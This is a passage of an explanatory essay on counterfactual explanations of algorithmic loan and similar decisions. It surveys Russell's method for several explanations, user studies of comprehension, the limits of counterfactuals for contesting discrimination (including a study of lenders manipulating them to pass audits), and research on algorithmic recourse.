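Some companies have taken up the idea. The University of Oxford's *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, written for a national assessment of the university's research, credits the paper with influencing Google's What-If Tool of 2018 and lists IBM, Accenture and Vodafone South Africa among the firms that have built counterfactuals into their products. The university had an interest in reporting a large impact. A tool for examining models also falls well short of the proposal, which would let anyone affected by a decision ask for an explanation.

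### Russell's method for several explanations

A single counterfactual may name something the applicant cannot change, even though a different change would also have led to success. The 2017 method could sometimes supply alternatives, because searches that start from different points may end at different local minima. In *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), Russell pointed out that this does not work for linear models, for which the formula has only one minimum, and designed a new method for them.

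Russell stopped raising λ step by step because large values make the search unstable. He instead minimised the distance under the strict condition that the model must return the desired result. For a linear model, standard software can solve this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Further rules keep the hypothetical data coherent. Russell used a data set on home loans from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, in which the months since a person's last missed payment can be an ordinary number or one of three codes, such as −9 for a missing credit record. Russell gave each code its own yes/no variable and required exactly one state to apply at a time. The same rule prevents fractional values for race. The earlier approach ran the search separately for each combination, which would have taken about four million runs on the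 FICO data. For yes/no features, Russell also replaced the MAD with a rescaled standard deviation. At least half of the people share the more common value of such a feature, so its MAD is always zero and the original formula would divide by zero.

The program finds a second explanation by ruling out the change it used in the first and searching again. In the invented loan case, it would first report a change in income, then rule that out and report a change in debt. If a new restriction leaves no solution, the program drops that restriction. It stops when an explanation repeats.

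Russell applied this to the same five law students, using a simpler linear model. Person 1 received three explanations of what would have put them below average: an LSAT score of 33.9, a grade average of 2.5, or being black. Person 5 received only one, an LSAT score of 36.4 instead of 18.3, because no other change would work without a higher score.

In one case from the FICO results, an application's only problem was a missing risk estimate, which the applicant could try to have supplied. Russell also described how an explanation might expose a faulty model. If applicants learned from it that a more recent missed payment would have helped, they could object that the model penalises good behaviour, though Russell's own model never did this.

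The later explanations in each list are much less useful. One of them changes 13 features at once and would require the applicant's oldest account to be 803 months (about 67 years) old instead of 88 months. Russell included these for completeness and advised against showing them to applicants. People might also use the explanations to manipulate their credit records. To address this, Russell proposed building more accurate models, so that a change that improves a person's score also makes them less likely to default.

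The 2019 method is restricted to linear models, so it does not cover neural networks, for which the original proposal was most attractive. Russell justified the restriction by arguing that linear models are reliable and widely used in industry, and left non-linear models to later work.

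## Whether counterfactuals help people understand, contest and change decisions

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tested their method on data sets, not on people, so their claims about its usefulness were predictions. Other researchers have since run experiments with users, trained models that produce misleading counterfactuals, and worked out when a loan applicant who follows a counterfactual's advice will still be refused.

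### Understanding the decision

Early experiments asked people how fair an explained decision seemed. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied them the cheapest car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight or froze their bank account. Some participants received no explanation, and others received one of four styles of explanation. The "sensitivity" style, which is close to a counterfactual, stated how much each item of data would have to differ to change the result. The other three listed how much each item counted, described a similar past customer, or gave statistics for people of the same age, gender or income.

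In interviews with 19 people in a British city, one participant approved of a loan refusal because the explanation offered alternatives, such as £2,000 more income or a smaller loan. Another found the exact figures arbitrary and "mean". In an online study, 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none across 12 cases, and the style made little difference to their ratings. But 65 people who compared all four styles for the same case rated the process as less fair when the explanation described a similar past customer than when it used the sensitivity style. Someone refused once by one lender, like the 325, sees at most one style, so the choice of style may matter little to her. Binns and colleagues asked participants whether they felt they understood the process but did not check whether they did, and no real model produced the explanations.

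Three years later there was still little evidence about comprehension. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals. Researchers had tested only 21% of them on users, and had compared only 7% with another method in a user study. Most of the existing tests favoured counterfactuals over no explanation, though in some, counterfactuals took more effort to follow. Keane and colleagues knew of no user study showing which distance formula matches people's own sense of a small change. The 2017 method favours changing as few features as possible, but in one series of experiments they reviewed, people rated explanations that changed two or three features much more highly than those that changed one.

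Experiments that measure people's performance rather than their satisfaction have given mixed results. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, cite several in which counterfactuals improved performance and several in which they did not. In their own experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with a model's help. One group received no explanation, another received scores for the importance of each feature, a third received ordinary counterfactuals with a single value for each feature, and the last received counterfactuals with intervals. In the loan case, the applicant would learn from an interval that any income between, say, £45,000 and £60,000 would have been enough, whereas an ordinary counterfactual would give only one such income.

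Participants first saw a house's features, the model's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The group given ordinary counterfactuals also did better, but not significantly (p = 0.079). Participants then saw only a house's features and guessed the model's prediction, which tests more directly whether they had learned how the model behaves. No group did significantly better than the others. In a final round, the interval group let the model make the estimate more often than the group without explanations, but only when participants could see all ten features. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between intervals and ordinary counterfactuals, though they call intervals superior. Their participants were also pricing houses, and it is easier to stay calm doing that than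 reading about one's own refusal.

A loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), found less favourable results. Participants who saw counterfactuals reported a poorer understanding of the explanation than those who saw feature-based explanations (p = 0.015). They also reported a poorer understanding of the information about the AI than those who received its output without an explanation (p = 0.039). However, six participants called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.

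A counterfactual gives the applicant one true fact about how the model treated her, but there is little evidence that people can infer the model's other behaviour from it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell did not promise that they could in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They accepted that counterfactuals may be insufficient where it matters how a system works, and wanted research on more general explanations to continue.

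### Contesting the decision

A loan applicant may suspect that the lender's model marked her down because of her race. A counterfactual that changes her race shows that the result depended on it, but one that leaves her race unchanged doesn't show whether it did, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledge. In their law-school test, which used the distance formula they recommended, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed both race and exam score, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. The same network made all five predictions, so the white students' counterfactuals did not reveal that it used race.

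Race can also be missing from a black applicant's explanation. Suppose she earns £30,000 and scores 57 when she needs 60. Each extra £5,000 of income adds a point, and the model deducts two points because she is black. Changing her race alone would raise her score only to 59, while an income of £45,000 would raise it to 60. The lender can therefore truthfully tell her that she would have been approved with an income of £45,000, even though the deduction for race accounts for two of the three points she lacked. The search for a counterfactual might instead find a different race combined with £5,000 more income, but only if the distance function treats a change of race as small. Some later methods leave race out of the search because nobody can act on advice to change it, so race never appears in their explanations.

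Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell concede that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias. They think analyzing many decisions is the best way to assess such bias, and doubt that any explanation of a single decision can do so. They also note that a decision's dependence on race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the use of race may be justified.

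The concession matters because Selbst and Powles wanted an explanation to let a person tell, at a minimum, whether she has a discrimination claim. A counterfactual that mentions only income does not let her do this, though one that mentions race may. A lender could come closer by reporting how the result varies with each item of data, including race. Even that would not reveal racial discrimination by a model that has no record of her race but penalises her address.

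Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compared counterfactuals with the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse. These notices give the principal reasons for the refusal, in practice no more than four. Under one officially suggested method, the lender lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who were only just approved. The list can include things she cannot change, which she may need to know about to contest the decision. A counterfactual chosen to suggest easy changes could omit those things and leave her believing that the outcome had been under her control. However, the notices are vaguer than counterfactuals, since a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

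Auditors might still use counterfactuals as statistical evidence, by comparing how much men and women would each have to change to get a loan. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest lender could train a model to pass such an audit. Because the search for a counterfactual can get stuck at a local minimum, they could train neural networks so that a search starting from people's real data would stop at a distant solution, about equally distant for both groups. They also used the training to find a small change to the data that led the search to a much closer solution. In their illustration, the lender alters a man's age by half a year before running the search, and he receives advice that is much easier to follow than a woman's.

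They tested this on German credit data and on data about violent crime in American communities, where the favourable prediction was low risk. With the 2017 method, the average distance in the crime data was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would have seen almost no disparity. After the small change, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.8. With other search methods, and on the credit data, the distance fell by a factor of roughly two to five. The manipulated model for the 2017 method was 80.9% accurate on the crime data, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model, so its accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

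The misleading counterfactuals are true, since the changes they describe would have produced a better result, but they mislead because much smaller changes would have done so too. Slack and colleagues found that starting the search from randomly altered data removed most of the advantage, but accuracy fell to about 75%. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller model also helped. The attack assumes that the lender knows which search method the auditor uses. The experiments show that the attack is possible, not that any lender has used it. The attack should fail against Russell's 2019 method for linear models, which does not get stuck at local minima.

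### Getting a better decision

Barocas and colleagues describe a man who is refused a loan and given a counterfactual in which he earns more. He moves to a better-paid job, but the lender refuses him again because its model also uses length of employment, which has gone back to zero. If he had waited for a raise in his old job, a smaller increase would have been enough, because his length of employment would have grown. The counterfactual mentioned only income, so he may not have known that the model used anything else.

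*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance, subtracts $225,000, and grants the loan if the result is zero or more. The last row of the table is an invented variation on this example.

| | Salary | Bank balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant today | $75,000 | $25,000 | −$25,000 |
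| Counterfactual that changes only salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | 0 |
| Smaller raise, with 30% of it saved | $85,000 | $28,000 | 0 |
| New job in another city, with $6,000 spent on moving | $100,000 | $19,000 | −$30,000 |

Under the counterfactual, she would get the loan with a raise of $25,000. But if she saves 30% of her salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, and the two together are enough, so she needed a smaller raise than advised. In the last row, she reaches the salary in the counterfactual but uses up savings to do so, and ends up further from the loan than when she started. As an example of advice that fails, Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill to increase its yield. The higher site is also colder, by about 1°C for every 100 metres, which may cancel the benefit.

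They prove that following a counterfactual is certain to work only if the features a person changes do not affect any others. They propose searching instead for the easiest action that would succeed once its effects on other features are included. To do this, the lender needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on the others. The basic version of the method assumes that these equations are complete and correct, and that no hidden factor influences several features at once. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had already explained that they did without causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public, even for a few measurements such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies.

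Advice that would get an applicant the loan may still not suit her. The usual distance function depends on the lender's data, so one lender might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income and another with $10,000, although the effort for her is the same. The lender also does not know that she needs a new job for its health insurance, or that she would only accept a loan at a low interest rate. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd workers preferred the nearest explanation in only 63.81% of cases. After a two-day study of credit applications with 41 people, the researchers built a model of how users choose between explanations, and it predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy.

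To tailor its advice, a lender would have to collect more information about applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice meant to give people more control would reduce their privacy. They also warn that a lender can choose advice that serves its own interests, for instance by telling an applicant how to qualify for the loan with the most profitable interest rate.

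The model may also change before she reapplies. Lenders regularly retrain credit models, for example after a recession or when borrowers change their behaviour. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) showed mathematically that trends over time can make advice invalid, even when it comes from methods designed to be robust. Predicting the trends from historical data solved part of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers decisions where places are limited. People who follow the advice then compete with one another and with new applicants, so someone can do everything advised and still be rejected. The paper proposes training a system to give advice that stays valid for a chosen period.

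Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell anticipated some of these problems. They recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, including some that change more than one feature, such as both income and career. This would help an applicant choose an option that suits her, but she would still have to work out the side effects of each change herself unless the lender modeled them. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender is unlikely to offer many options if it worries that people will use them to reconstruct its model.

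The lender could protect her from the effects of retraining by keeping the old model for her or promising her the loan by contract. A promise that depended only on income would also protect the man who changed jobs. Barocas and colleagues describe this suggestion by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell as a call for the law to treat counterfactuals as promises, but the three wrote only that controllers could agree to such terms. Many lenders would probably refuse, since they would be lending on an outdated estimate of risk.

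Even when counterfactuals fail as advice, they can help a loan applicant find errors in the lender's records, and correcting a record does not affect her job or savings. She may still look in the wrong place if the counterfactual mentions income but the error is in her debts, so several counterfactuals are better than one for this purpose too.

### The burden on the individual

Edwards and Veale object to relying on individual explanations at all. In "Slave to the Algorithm?" they argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation, so the right could give an illusion of remedy, which they called a "transparency fallacy". They put more hope in duties that apply before anyone complains, such as impact assessments and the certification of systems.

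The experience of CK, the woman in the 2025 judgment, supports them. She was still in litigation six years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour. A counterfactual would not have spared her that, because anyone who receives one must still check their records and challenge the controller, or find a way to earn more.

A counterfactual reduces the work of checking. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested that trusted third parties could request counterfactuals through a software interface, so that affected people would not have to do all the auditing themselves. They left open who would pay for this. Given the results of Slack and colleagues, auditors would be unwise to rely on counterfactuals alone. Barocas and colleagues would consider placing a duty on the lender to give explanations in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

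The measures Edwards and Veale prefer could prevent some bad decisions, but an impact assessment would not tell a refused applicant whether her file contains a mistake. Individual claims can also benefit other people. CK's case produced a ruling on what controllers throughout the EU must explain, and Article 80 of the GDPR lets people have a non-profit organisation bring a complaint on their behalf.
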